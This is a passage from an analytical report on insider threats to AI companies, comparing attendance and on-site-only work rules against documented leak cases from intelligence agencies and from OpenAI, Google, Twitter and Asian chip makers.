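In the same notice, the FBI advised employers to do as much of their hiring and onboarding as possible in person. This costs far less than bringing everyone back to the office permanently. A programmer in China using an Arizona resident's name cannot attend an interview in San Francisco. But if employers meet the applicant only once, an accomplice could go to the interview, show genuine documents, collect the laptop and hand the job over to the programmer. The accomplice would need to know enough about programming to get through the interview, which is easier if the employer asks the technical questions later by video.

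An attendance rule closes most of that gap, because somebody has to be at the desk several days a week, answering questions and doing work that colleagues can see. The accomplice would need to be able to do the job, and North Korea would then have little use for the programmer abroad. The rule works only if it has no exceptions. A company that requires its researchers to come into the office but hires remote contractors to maintain its software still offers the kind of job these workers usually look for.

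Removing the remote connection adds less protection here than it did against the hackers at Twitter and LastPass. It would stop an employee from coming in on Mondays and Tuesdays and letting someone else log in for the rest of the week. It would also protect a company that enforces attendance poorly, because a worker who never came in could not do any work.

### False applicants at Anthropic

AI companies pay well and hire many programmers, so they are obvious targets for the same scheme. Anthropic told investors in the securities filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026 that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026).

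Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Anthropic's list also includes human extinction and its chief executive's reputation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. But the warning about applicants describes something that had already happened. Anthropic gave no number in that sentence and did not say who the applicants worked for, what they wanted or whether any were hired.

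Some may have wanted only a salary. Their motive matters less to an AI company than to a company with few valuable secrets, because a worker who came for the salary can still sell a training method or hand it over when their home government asks. In-person hiring and an attendance rule would screen out most applicants who plan to work from another country, whatever their motive.

### Spies who come to the office

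An on-site requirement doesn't keep out a spy who is willing to come to work. A state can plant a candidate who applies under their real name, or it can offer money to an existing employee or threaten their family. Twitter, for example, had employees who secretly worked for Saudi Arabia.

According to Constantin, Anthropic warned in the same filing that competitors and people backed by foreign states could pressure its staff after they join. This pressure can also happen outside work. American prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US government.

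AI companies already seem to be preparing for spies in their offices by limiting what each person on site can reach. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta's laboratory for its most advanced AI has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

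Spying is still harder and riskier for a state that has to use people on site. One programmer abroad can apply to dozens of companies under different names and loses little if one of them finds out. An agent in the office can usually hold only one job, may need a visa and can go to prison. North Korea would find it hard to place many of its citizens in Californian offices. China and Russia have more people who could plausibly apply, and China can also put pressure on employees who have relatives there.

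## What do the big government leaks by on-site insiders show?

The best-known American leakers worked under something close to an on-site-only rule. They could read the secrets only on guarded premises, and they got them out anyway. People who doubt the rule often cite these cases, which show that on-site work is not enough to stop an insider. But the cases leave open whether it reduces the risk, because almost everyone with access to such secrets worked on site, including the people who never leaked.

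### Los Alamos

The US Army put the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs on an isolated mesa in New Mexico. Guards checked passes at the gates, censors read the mail, and many scientists lived on the site with their families. Two physicists still gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and neither knew about the other.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, was already a Soviet spy when he arrived at Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945 he met a courier in Santa Fe and handed over notes that included a sketch of the bomb. Theodore Hall, whom the laboratory had recruited from Harvard at 18, offered to help Soviet contacts in New York while on leave in autumn 1944. American codebreakers later identified both men from Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

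The two spies took know-how, the closest thing in the 1940s to algorithmic insights. They understood the design because they had worked on it, so they could write it down from memory anywhere. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that scientists from different groups discuss their problems at a regular colloquium. These meetings sped up the work and let both spies learn about more than their own part of it.

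### Files on discs and drives

Later leakers took far more material than anyone could memorise. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, worked in a secure room at a base near Baghdad in 2009 and 2010. Soldiers there listened to music on discs they brought in. Manning brought in a rewritable disc labelled as a Lady Gaga album, filled it with secret files and carried it back to her quarters. She sent hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The Army found out because she told a former hacker about the leak in an online chat, and he reported her.

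Harold Martin, a contractor who worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, took papers and files home for about 20 years. When the FBI searched his house in Maryland in August 2016, it seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it secret, and found documents in his car and a shed. Prosecutors never showed that he had passed anything on. Fifty terabytes would hold 50 copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.

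Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. After a dispute at work, managers removed some of his administrator rights but missed others. In April 2016 he used the remaining rights to restore his access and copy a backup of the tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish in March 2017. A CIA task force later concluded that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable media. The CIA learned of the theft only from WikiLeaks. The task force warned that the agency might still have been unaware of it if Schulte had quietly given the tools to a foreign state.

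Edward Snowden looked after computers for the NSA in Hawaii, also as a contractor. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates his first mass download to July 2012, ten months before he flew to Hong Kong, and puts the total at about 1.5 million documents. He used ordinary programs that download web pages in bulk, searched colleagues' network drives, and got several colleagues to give him their login details. His job involved moving large numbers of files between servers, so the traffic set off no alarm. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked him about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job.

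The committee was hostile to Snowden, and he and other critics rejected its conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). Committee staff interviewed officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues, but not the colleagues themselves. The committee's account of how he removed the files is probably more reliable than its account of his motives, because it could draw on the NSA's forensic work.

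In that account, Snowden could steal files from one on-site desk but apparently not from another because their equipment differed. NSA Hawaii was replacing its desktop computers with thin clients. To save money, it let some staff run the new virtual desktops on ordinary computers, which left a loophole that Snowden used to copy files. In March 2013 he moved to a job with access to more documents, but his new desk did not have one of these hybrid machines, so he had to drive 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to get the documents out. Both desks were at NSA facilities with the same ban on working from home.

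### What Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw

Jack Teixeira was a junior computer technician in an Air National Guard intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He maintained a Top Secret network, so he could also read what was on it. He posted secrets to a group on the chat platform Discord, and later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes what the people around him knew.

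The FBI believes he started posting in February 2022, at first by rewriting what he had read. In July or August someone saw him looking at intelligence reports that he did not need for his job and told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down.

On 15 September a member of the unit saw Teixeira reading intelligence again and copying something onto a sticky note. Someone confronted him and told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had shredded it. His supervisor and a colleague wrote a memo, and he was ordered to stop taking notes and to stop researching subjects outside his job.

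At an intelligence briefing on 25 October, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer some himself, apparently with Top Secret information. He claimed the information was also publicly available, but the investigators did not believe him. His superiors again ordered him to stop and wrote a second memo.

On 30 January 2023 a colleague again caught Teixeira reading intelligence. This time more senior people in the squadron heard about three of the four incidents. They discussed the incidents, then gave security officials a much milder version and left out the memos, so the officials did not investigate. The FBI arrested him on 13 April.

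The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people in the unit had understood their duty to report him and deliberately failed to. Some members feared security officials would "overreact". Others thought telling a supervisor was enough, because the Air Force's instructions on reporting were inconsistent. Formal discipline for airmen on federal duty required coordination with a squadron in Maryland, so supervisors tended to write another memo instead.

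Investigators think the leak might have ended several months earlier if any of the three had come forward. A report would not have prevented the leak altogether, because Teixeira had been posting for about five months before the first recorded sighting. But he started posting photographs of marked documents only around January 2023, after three of the four incidents, so a proper report in September could have kept those photographs off the internet.

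The night shift gave him the privacy he needed. When the unit had no intelligence missions at night, a crew of three had the facility to themselves. It was an open-storage facility, where staff could leave secret material out instead of locking it in safes. The crew's main job was to keep the heating and air conditioning running and answer the phones. Inspections and other tasks could leave one person alone for hours. The unit did not monitor printing and had no rules about printouts, so anyone on the shift could print stacks of secret documents unnoticed.

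Daytime security was not much better. Staff left computers unlocked, followed each other through doors without badging in and did not always wear their badges. The unit also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. The briefings gave them secrets they did not need and made it harder for colleagues to tell whether Teixeira's curiosity was improper.

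Yet working among other people did change how Teixeira leaked. He reportedly feared being caught copying out text in the secure work centre, so he began taking documents home to photograph, and nothing at the exit stopped him from leaving with them.

### Two recent cases

Abraham Lemma worked on the State Department's intelligence help desk. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026), he admitted in November 2026 to conspiring with senior Ethiopian officials to send them dozens of highly classified documents, notes and photographs. Many were about an armed conflict in Ethiopia. He agreed to a sentence of between 10 and almost 22 years.

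His job included moving information between classified and unclassified systems and copying it to discs and USB drives, according to ClearanceJobs' *State Department Finds a Mole While Doing a Post Teixeira Review* (2023). He did that job in the evenings and worked at the Justice Department during the day. The State Department's programme for spotting risky insiders missed him. The department found him through a 60-day security review that it began after Teixeira's arrest, according to PBS's *U.S. contractor originally from Ethiopia arrested on espionage charges, Justice Department says*.

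The original charges covered less than eight months of copying, from December 2022 to August 2023, but he admitted to a conspiracy that began in 2021. Investigators may therefore underestimate how long a spy has been active, even after catching him.

Nathan Laatsch was a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), in the division that looks for insider threats. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer it secrets. He included pictures of his identity cards with his name and photograph blacked out, but left enough visible for investigators to identify him, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. An undercover FBI agent then wrote to him, posing as an official of that government.

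Laatsch copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk, folded the pages and carried them out in his clothing to his home, where he could type them up. Cameras filmed him stuffing notes into his socks. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park, and the FBI collected it. He then asked for citizenship in return for more secrets, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, and took out more notes between 15 and 27 May. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026.

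The cameras worked because investigators already knew from the email whom to watch. Without it, a man writing on a notepad at his desk would have seemed to be doing his job. An employee could also carry a training method out of a company in handwritten notes.

### Nine cases compared

| Insider and site | Controls at the site | How the material left | How long it went on | How investigators found out |
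|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, Los Alamos | Fences, guards, passes, mail censorship | Notes and a sketch, handed to a courier | About two years there, within a longer spying career | Decoded Soviet telegrams |
| Hall, Los Alamos | The same | Notes and conversations with couriers | At least 1944 to 1945 | Decoded Soviet telegrams |
| Manning, Iraq | Secure room, but soldiers brought in music discs | Rewritable discs | Several months | An online acquaintance reported her |
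| Martin, NSA and other agencies | Guarded buildings, security clearances | Papers and digital media taken home | About 20 years | A tip about odd Twitter messages, according to press reports |
| Snowden, NSA Hawaii | Logged network, partial switch to thin clients | Removable media | About ten months | Newspapers published the documents |
| Schulte, CIA | Closed network, shared administrator passwords | A copied backup, apparently on a removable drive | One known theft | WikiLeaks published the tools |
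| Teixeira, Cape Cod | Top Secret facility, no monitoring of printing | Rewritten text, then printouts taken home | About 14 months | His posts spread online |
| Lemma, State Department | Secure facility, but permission to copy to removable media | Copied text, notes and photographs | More than two years | A review after Teixeira's arrest |
| Laatsch, DIA | Secure workspace with cameras | Handwritten notes in his clothing | About a month | His own email offering secrets |

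None of the investigations that caught the leakers in these nine cases began with a colleague's report. Most began outside the building, with a publication, a tip or an intercepted message. Publication exposed Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira, but a spy who wants to sell model weights or a training method has a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

### Failures of presence and failures to apply the rules

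The hardest weakness to fix, which Fuchs, Hall and Laatsch exposed, is that guards can't search what someone remembers. More thorough searches might have found Laatsch's notes, but he could have memorised a little each day instead.

The bulk thefts were easier to prevent. Soldiers in Manning's unit treated discs in a secure room as normal. The CIA left Schulte with some of his administrator rights after deciding that he should not have them. Teixeira's superiors had a duty to report him and wrote memos instead. In all three cases, people in the organisation did not carry out a rule or decision that could have stopped the leak.

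In other cases, the control did not exist or the employer had made an exception to it. Teixeira's unit had no check on printing. The State Department allowed Lemma to copy files because his job required it. The House Intelligence Committee judged that three fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took: automatically detecting bulk downloads, disabling removable media on the computers of staff who did not need it, and requiring a second person to take part in copying data to such media. All three would also work on a network that people could reach from home.

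These cases therefore support controlling how model weights can be copied. A company that brought everyone on site but left USB ports enabled would repeat the mistake that let Snowden and Schulte take so much.

Even so, poor enforcement does not fully excuse the rule. The NSA, the CIA and the State Department had large security staffs, decades of practice and the power to send leakers to prison. If they failed to apply their own rules, an AI company with a newer security programme will probably fail sometimes too.

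Requiring on-site work lets colleagues watch each other only if they are there at the same time. Manning and Teixeira worked nights, Lemma worked evenings, and Snowden returned to his old desk after hours. AI researchers often start long training runs that someone has to look after overnight. A company that relies on staff watching each other would need to have enough people on-site during those hours or restrict what one person can do alone.

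Many organisations also let technical support staff read what is stored on the systems they maintain, though the work rarely requires it. Snowden, Teixeira, Lemma and Laatsch all had such jobs. In Teixeira's unit, some people wrongly believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find.

### How often colleagues notice and report

Security managers often argue that colleagues are the best source of warning about insiders. In ASIS International's *How to Create an Insider Threat Early Warning System*, former CIA officer Val LeTellier argues that people know how their colleagues normally behave and quickly sense when something has changed, and that email and conference calls weaken this sense. He offers this as professional judgement, without data comparing on-site and remote work.

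Older studies give some idea of how often insiders showed warning signs. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of insider sabotage in a 2005 report. About 80% of the saboteurs had already caused concern at work, for example through lateness, arguments or poor performance. But in their 2004 report on 23 incidents at banks and other financial companies, most of them fraud or theft, only 27% of the insiders had caused such concern.

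A spy has more in common with the thieves than with the saboteurs, who are often angry and show it. A thief usually wants to keep the job and the access. In the financial cases, someone else often knew about the plan, but mostly an accomplice or someone who stood to gain. Co-workers knew in about a fifth of incidents.

Both studies started with known offenders, so they can't show how many honest employees behave in the same way. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, one of whom is a thief, and 10% of the honest staff go through a difficult period that worries their colleagues. If colleagues report everyone who worries them, including the thief, security officers will receive about 100 reports about innocent people and one about the thief. The officers need a way to check these reports discreetly, or they will soon stop taking them seriously.

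People who notice a warning sign may also not report it. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, found in the early 2000s that supervisors and co-workers reported very little. They were reluctant to tell security officers about a colleague's drinking, debts or marriage because they saw no link to espionage and did not want to damage a career. They said they were much more willing to report behaviour that plainly threatened security.

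Teixeira's unit failed even that easier test. His colleagues saw him read and copy secrets that he had no reason to see, but they did not report it outside the squadron. In the Air Force Inspector General's group sessions with 199 members of the wing, 80% called the security training ineffective. Many wanted practical exercises and group discussions instead of another item on an annual training day.

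Still, colleagues noticed Teixeira four times, and nobody would have seen a sticky note on a desk at home. Because they worked alongside him, the Air Force had a chance to stop him early. A company that adopts an on-site-only rule for this reason has to make reporting easy and ensure that reports reach someone outside the team.

### Why on-site leakers prove so little about the rule

If almost all classified work takes place on site, almost all leakers will be on site too, whether or not the on-site rule reduces leaks. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the recorded cases come mostly from one kind of workplace. The nine cases alone therefore don't show that on-site work fails to reduce leaks.

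Suppose that staff work 980,000 hours on secret material on site and 20,000 hours remotely, and that 49 leaks come from the on-site work and one from the remote work. Almost all the leaks would come from on-site work, but both places would have the same rate of one leak per 20,000 hours, so the figures would be no reason to prefer either.

A much higher risk at home could also go undetected. The table keeps the 98% share fixed and varies the risk per hour of off-site work. The last column shows the probability that nine leaks picked at random would all be on site.

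| Risk of an off-site hour compared with an on-site hour | Expected off-site leaks out of 50 | Chance that nine out of nine leaks are on site |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 91% |
| The same | 1 | 83% |
| Twice | 2 | 70% |
| Five times | 4.6 | 42% |
| Ten times | 8.5 | 19% |

Even if remote work were five times as risky, it would not be surprising for all nine leakers to have worked on site. The 98% is an assumption, but the true figure for Top Secret work may well be higher, which would make the list even less informative. The nine are also not a random sample, because people cite them for having worked on site.

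Agencies keep their most valuable secrets in guarded buildings and vet the people who work there. Even with a better count of leaks, a difference in leak rates between on-site and remote work could come from the secrets or the people instead of the place. A fairer comparison would use organisations where similar staff do similar work at home and in the office.

A list of successful insiders also leaves out the leaks that an on-site rule prevented. An analyst who decides against photographing a document because the guard at the door makes it too risky leaves no court record. An employee whose colleague reports him early, and whose employer quietly removes his access, does not become well known. The list also omits the outsiders whom an on-site-only rule keeps away, and keeping them away may be the rule's greatest benefit.

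These cases show that requiring on-site work is not enough to prevent leaks. All nine people carried secrets out of guarded buildings, with methods ranging from a pencil sketch to a copied server backup. The cases don't prove that the rule works, because there is no record of how many leakers it deterred, if any.

### The two-person rule and other fixes

NSA staff already worked on site at the time of Snowden's disclosures. The agency responded by trying to reduce what one person could do alone. Congress's intelligence committees directed it to adopt a two-person rule, which requires a second authorised person to approve or take part in a sensitive action. The rule was to cover the agency's most powerful system administrators and some of those one level below. The agency's own plan applied the idea to copying data onto removable media and to entering data centres.

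If each administrator has a 2% chance of being dishonest, the chance that two independently chosen administrators are both dishonest is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The benefit of requiring a second person's approval shrinks if that person approves requests without looking or trusts a friend's explanation. According to the committee, Snowden's colleagues gave him their own login details, so some of them might have approved a file transfer too.

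The NSA was slow to put its plan into practice. It drew up 40 measures, and its director wanted them all finished by June 2015. In an audit published in August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven that dealt with privileged users. The agency had carried out two effectively and two partly, and had not effectively carried out the other three. Two-person access to data centres was one of the measures it had partly carried out. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

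The agency had also promised to cut the number of people allowed to copy data to removable media. It could not show that it had done so, because it did not know how many there had been. It had kept the names on a manual list, and the file had become corrupted in the months before the leak. After the NSA made everyone reapply in early 2014, the number of approved people rose steadily for a year. NSA officials told the auditors that they had acted under pressure to limit the danger quickly, and that no set of measures could remove insider risk entirely. Martin kept taking material home until 2016, three years after Snowden's leak.

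The Air National Guard responded to Teixeira's leaks mainly by disciplining 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removing the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The Air Force gave his group's intelligence mission to other units. Punishment on that scale gives supervisors a strong reason to report the next person they suspect, but it may also give them a reason to hide any delay in reporting.

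The State Department's review had a clearer result because it led to Lemma. He had permission to copy files, so blocking removable media for ordinary staff would not have stopped him. A two-person rule might have, if the second person had asked why a help-desk technician was copying intelligence reports about Ethiopia. That rule would not have stopped Laatsch, because he could write on a notepad without anyone's approval.

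## What do thefts from AI and chip companies show?

Work arrangements vary more among technology companies than among intelligence agencies. Some companies let engineers log in from home or another continent, while others search staff at the gate. Six cases, from OpenAI, Google, Twitter and three Asian chip makers, cover both kinds of workplace. An attendance rule would probably not have prevented any of them. An on-site-only rule would have blocked the reported method at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and some of the activity at Google and Twitter. At OpenAI, Samsung and SK Hynix, the accused used what they could reach inside the building.

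### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

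Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's work with governments. If people talked there for roughly six hours on each of the two days, which is a guess, the recorder would have picked up about 108,000 words at 150 words a minute, as many as a long book. A competitor could find even one meeting about a new training method worth the risk.

Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. Cameras filmed him near the room on several dates before staff found the recorder. Prosecutors say other footage shows him going in and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reports that the FBI searched a bag he had left at the office and found a second, identical recorder. OpenAI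 has said it had evidence that he planned to place more recorders.

The company fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room could not have captured the weights, because they contain far too much data to convey in speech.

These are allegations. Alfozan faces one count under a law against secretly recording conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). At a hearing in November, the judge worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors have said they are still investigating and could bring more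 charges (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*).

Prosecutors say that he often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the United States the day after his arrest. The prosecutors have not said what he wanted to do with the recordings.

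His lawyers reply that he booked one-way tickets for the family more than two weeks before the alleged installation because the couple planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They also say he has lived in the United States for 15 years, was about to have his citizenship interview and always meant to return. A plan to return would explain the tickets, but it would not explain a recorder behind a television.

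If the allegations are true, neither an attendance rule nor an on-site-only rule would by itself have kept the recorder out. Whoever planted it had to be in the building, and an attendance rule would have given Alfozan more days there. An on-site-only rule would have helped only through the searches and room controls that can come with it, such as the device ban and biometric door checks at ISL4. A company could lock its executive conference room without changing where anyone works. If the executives had met by video from home, there would have been no shared room to bug, though a spy could have attacked one of their laptops instead.

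The office also helped OpenAI catch the suspect. Staff found the recorder behind a television within about two days, and the company had camera footage to check. Detection took far longer in Mandiant's espionage cases, with a median of 122 days, but network intruders leave no physical device for staff to find.

### What OpenAI's staff could look up

Alfozan allegedly did some of his research without leaving his desk. A court filing describes how he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were most likely to meet Saudi ministers (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Investigators also allege that he asked chatbots about meeting rooms, their capacities and the leadership's calendars, according to Information Age.

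When employees' permissions are too broad, an AI assistant that can read every document an employee is allowed to open helps a spy find information quickly. Without the assistant, the spy would have to search through folders or ask colleagues, who might wonder why an engineer wanted to know who was travelling to Riyadh.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had worried for years about how much everyone could read. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace chat service.

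OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. The company and one of the five people said that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work. One source said that in August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

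The five are anonymous, and some of what they describe is in the past. Their account and the company's reply can both be true, because a company can restrict access to its weights and still leave many of its algorithmic insights in code that most engineers can read. Some of the staff who raised concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about those concerns.

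Under an on-site-only rule, OpenAI's employees could still have read the same material, but only on site. The rule would have kept an outsider with a stolen login out of the monorepo, which is a substantial benefit when one account gives access to so much.

### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. For nearly a year from May 2022, he copied confidential documents to his personal cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, he pasted material into a note-taking program on his Google laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. Google's software for stopping employees from sending out confidential files did not catch the PDFs.

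A jury found in January 2026 that he had stolen trade secrets running to more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This was engineering know-how rather than model weights, and closer to algorithmic insights, though much of it concerned hardware. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages come to about six megabytes, so copying them would not have triggered an egress limit meant to protect a terabyte of weights.

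While he worked for Google, Ding was building a career in China. In June 2022 a young technology company there offered him a job as chief technology officer. He was in China from 29 October to 25 March 2023 and attended meetings to raise money from investors. The trip covered about 40% of the period in which he was uploading files. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, and in November he presented it to investors in Beijing.

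In December 2023 another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance of a Google building, so that he appeared to be at work in the United States while he was in China. If a company enforces an attendance rule by counting badge scans, an employee can evade it by having a colleague scan their badge. This does not work for long if a manager expects to see the person. It would not work at all under an on-site-only rule, because Ding could not have done his work from China.

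According to the indictment, Google's investigators detected another upload that Ding had made from China that month. He told them he had only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google learned of his presentation in Beijing at the end of December, after he had resigned. It searched his past network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads. Security staff also checked the camera footage at the entrance and saw the colleague with his badge.

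An attendance rule would not have prevented the theft, because Ding had been uploading files for five months before the long trip and could have done so from his desk. But if Google had required him to work in the office, he would have had to explain an absence of almost five months, and the explanation might have led someone to look at his account a year earlier.

An on-site-only rule would have stopped the upload from China, but not uploads from a Google office where computers could reach a personal cloud account. To prevent those, Google would have had to disconnect the sensitive network from the internet, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for the most valuable models, or block personal cloud accounts, which it could also do for staff working from home.

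The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and each carries up to ten years in prison. The court set sentencing for 1 September. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

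The judge thought the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyer had argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets, Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports. The ruling should worry Google more than reassure it, because a disorganized thief with no proven help from a state took its confidential files for about a year.

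### Saudi Arabia's insiders at Twitter

In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement from 2019, FBI special agent Letitia Wu accused two Twitter employees in San Francisco of looking up private data about users of interest to Saudi officials.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with media organisations in the Middle East. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of the San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs, including an official who worked for a member of the royal family. Abouammo and the official met again in London that December, and the official gave him a watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for at least $20,000. Within a week of that meeting, Abouammo started looking up the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi government. The official paid him at least $300,000 in all. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years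 in prison.

Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Wu alleges that he looked up the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015. He began within a week of a day trip to Washington, during which he was in contact with people working for the Saudi government. On 14 June alone he looked up about 5,500 users, possibly with bulk searches. That was a Sunday, so he may well have been at home.

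He was certainly away from the office in July and August, when he spent a month of approved leave in Saudi Arabia and kept looking up users from there. He also connected his Twitter laptop, which could open the company's internal systems, to the network of a Saudi marketing company. Prosecutors accuse that company's owner, who had introduced him to the official, of acting for a foreign government.

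Someone could have dictated the information in a short call, which controls on file transfers would not have caught. One Saturday in June, Alzabarah looked up four users around midday. That afternoon the official saved a note about them, with details such as one man's approximate age and type of phone.

Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, took his laptop and escorted him from the building. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next morning with his family and resigned by email during the journey. Later press reports said that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about him. If so, Twitter's own monitoring did not uncover the case, even though Alzabarah, an engineer, had accessed thousands of accounts in a day.

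An attendance rule would have made little difference, because both men had jobs at the San Francisco office and an employee on approved leave does not break such a rule. An on-site-only rule would have stopped the lookups from Saudi Arabia and kept the laptop in California, but either man could still have opened the same records at his desk.

The main weakness was that both men had access to users' private information, which neither job required. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have kept his access from an earlier arrangement. After December 2015, Twitter restricted such access to people whose duties required it. If it had done so a year earlier, both men would have needed another way to get the information, whether they worked on site or remotely.

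### Phones, notebooks and paper at the chip makers

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced way of making chips. One had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chip-making equipment. Prosecutors said he asked former colleagues for confidential technical material and photographed it to help his new employer improve its machines and win orders from TSMC. They sought sentences of up to 14 years.

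According to Taiwanese press reports, the colleagues opened the files on company laptops while working remotely, and someone photographed the screens with a phone. TSMC restricts camera phones inside its plants, but it could not enforce this in a home or a café. It discovered the leak when its monitoring detected unusual file access.

An on-site-only rule with a phone ban would have blocked the method that the newspapers described. Of the six cases, this case is the best argument for using such a rule against insiders. The engineers could still have copied the material by hand, but that is slower and a colleague would be more likely to notice. An attendance rule would not have helped, because the engineers could have come in every day and opened the files elsewhere in the evening.

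Two South Korean cases show how determined employees can take secrets from buildings that already have such controls. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung staff, over memory-chip technology that reached CXMT, a Chinese competitor. They said one researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before he moved to CXMT. A chip recipe is a long list of temperatures, times and materials, so it is easier to write down than to memorize. The charges came years after he had left Samsung.

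At SK Hynix, another Korean memory-chip maker, a Chinese employee printed about 3,000 pages of technical documents in 2022, shortly before she left for the Chinese company Huawei. A court convicted her in 2024. Korean newspapers reported that SK Hynix banned portable storage and kept records of what staff printed. Those records helped show what she had taken but did not stop her. Printed on one side, 3,000 pages weigh about 15 kilograms, so she would have needed several trips or a very heavy bag. Guards who search bags have a good chance of finding that much paper, but a much smaller chance of finding one researcher's handwritten notes.

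### Six cases compared

The table leaves out the attendance rule, because it would probably have prevented none of the six.

| Case | Where the person was | What they took | How it got out | How it came to light | Would an on-site-only rule have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | In the office | Conversations, if the recorder worked | Hidden recorder, which staff found first | Staff found the recorder | No, unless it came with searches or locked rooms |
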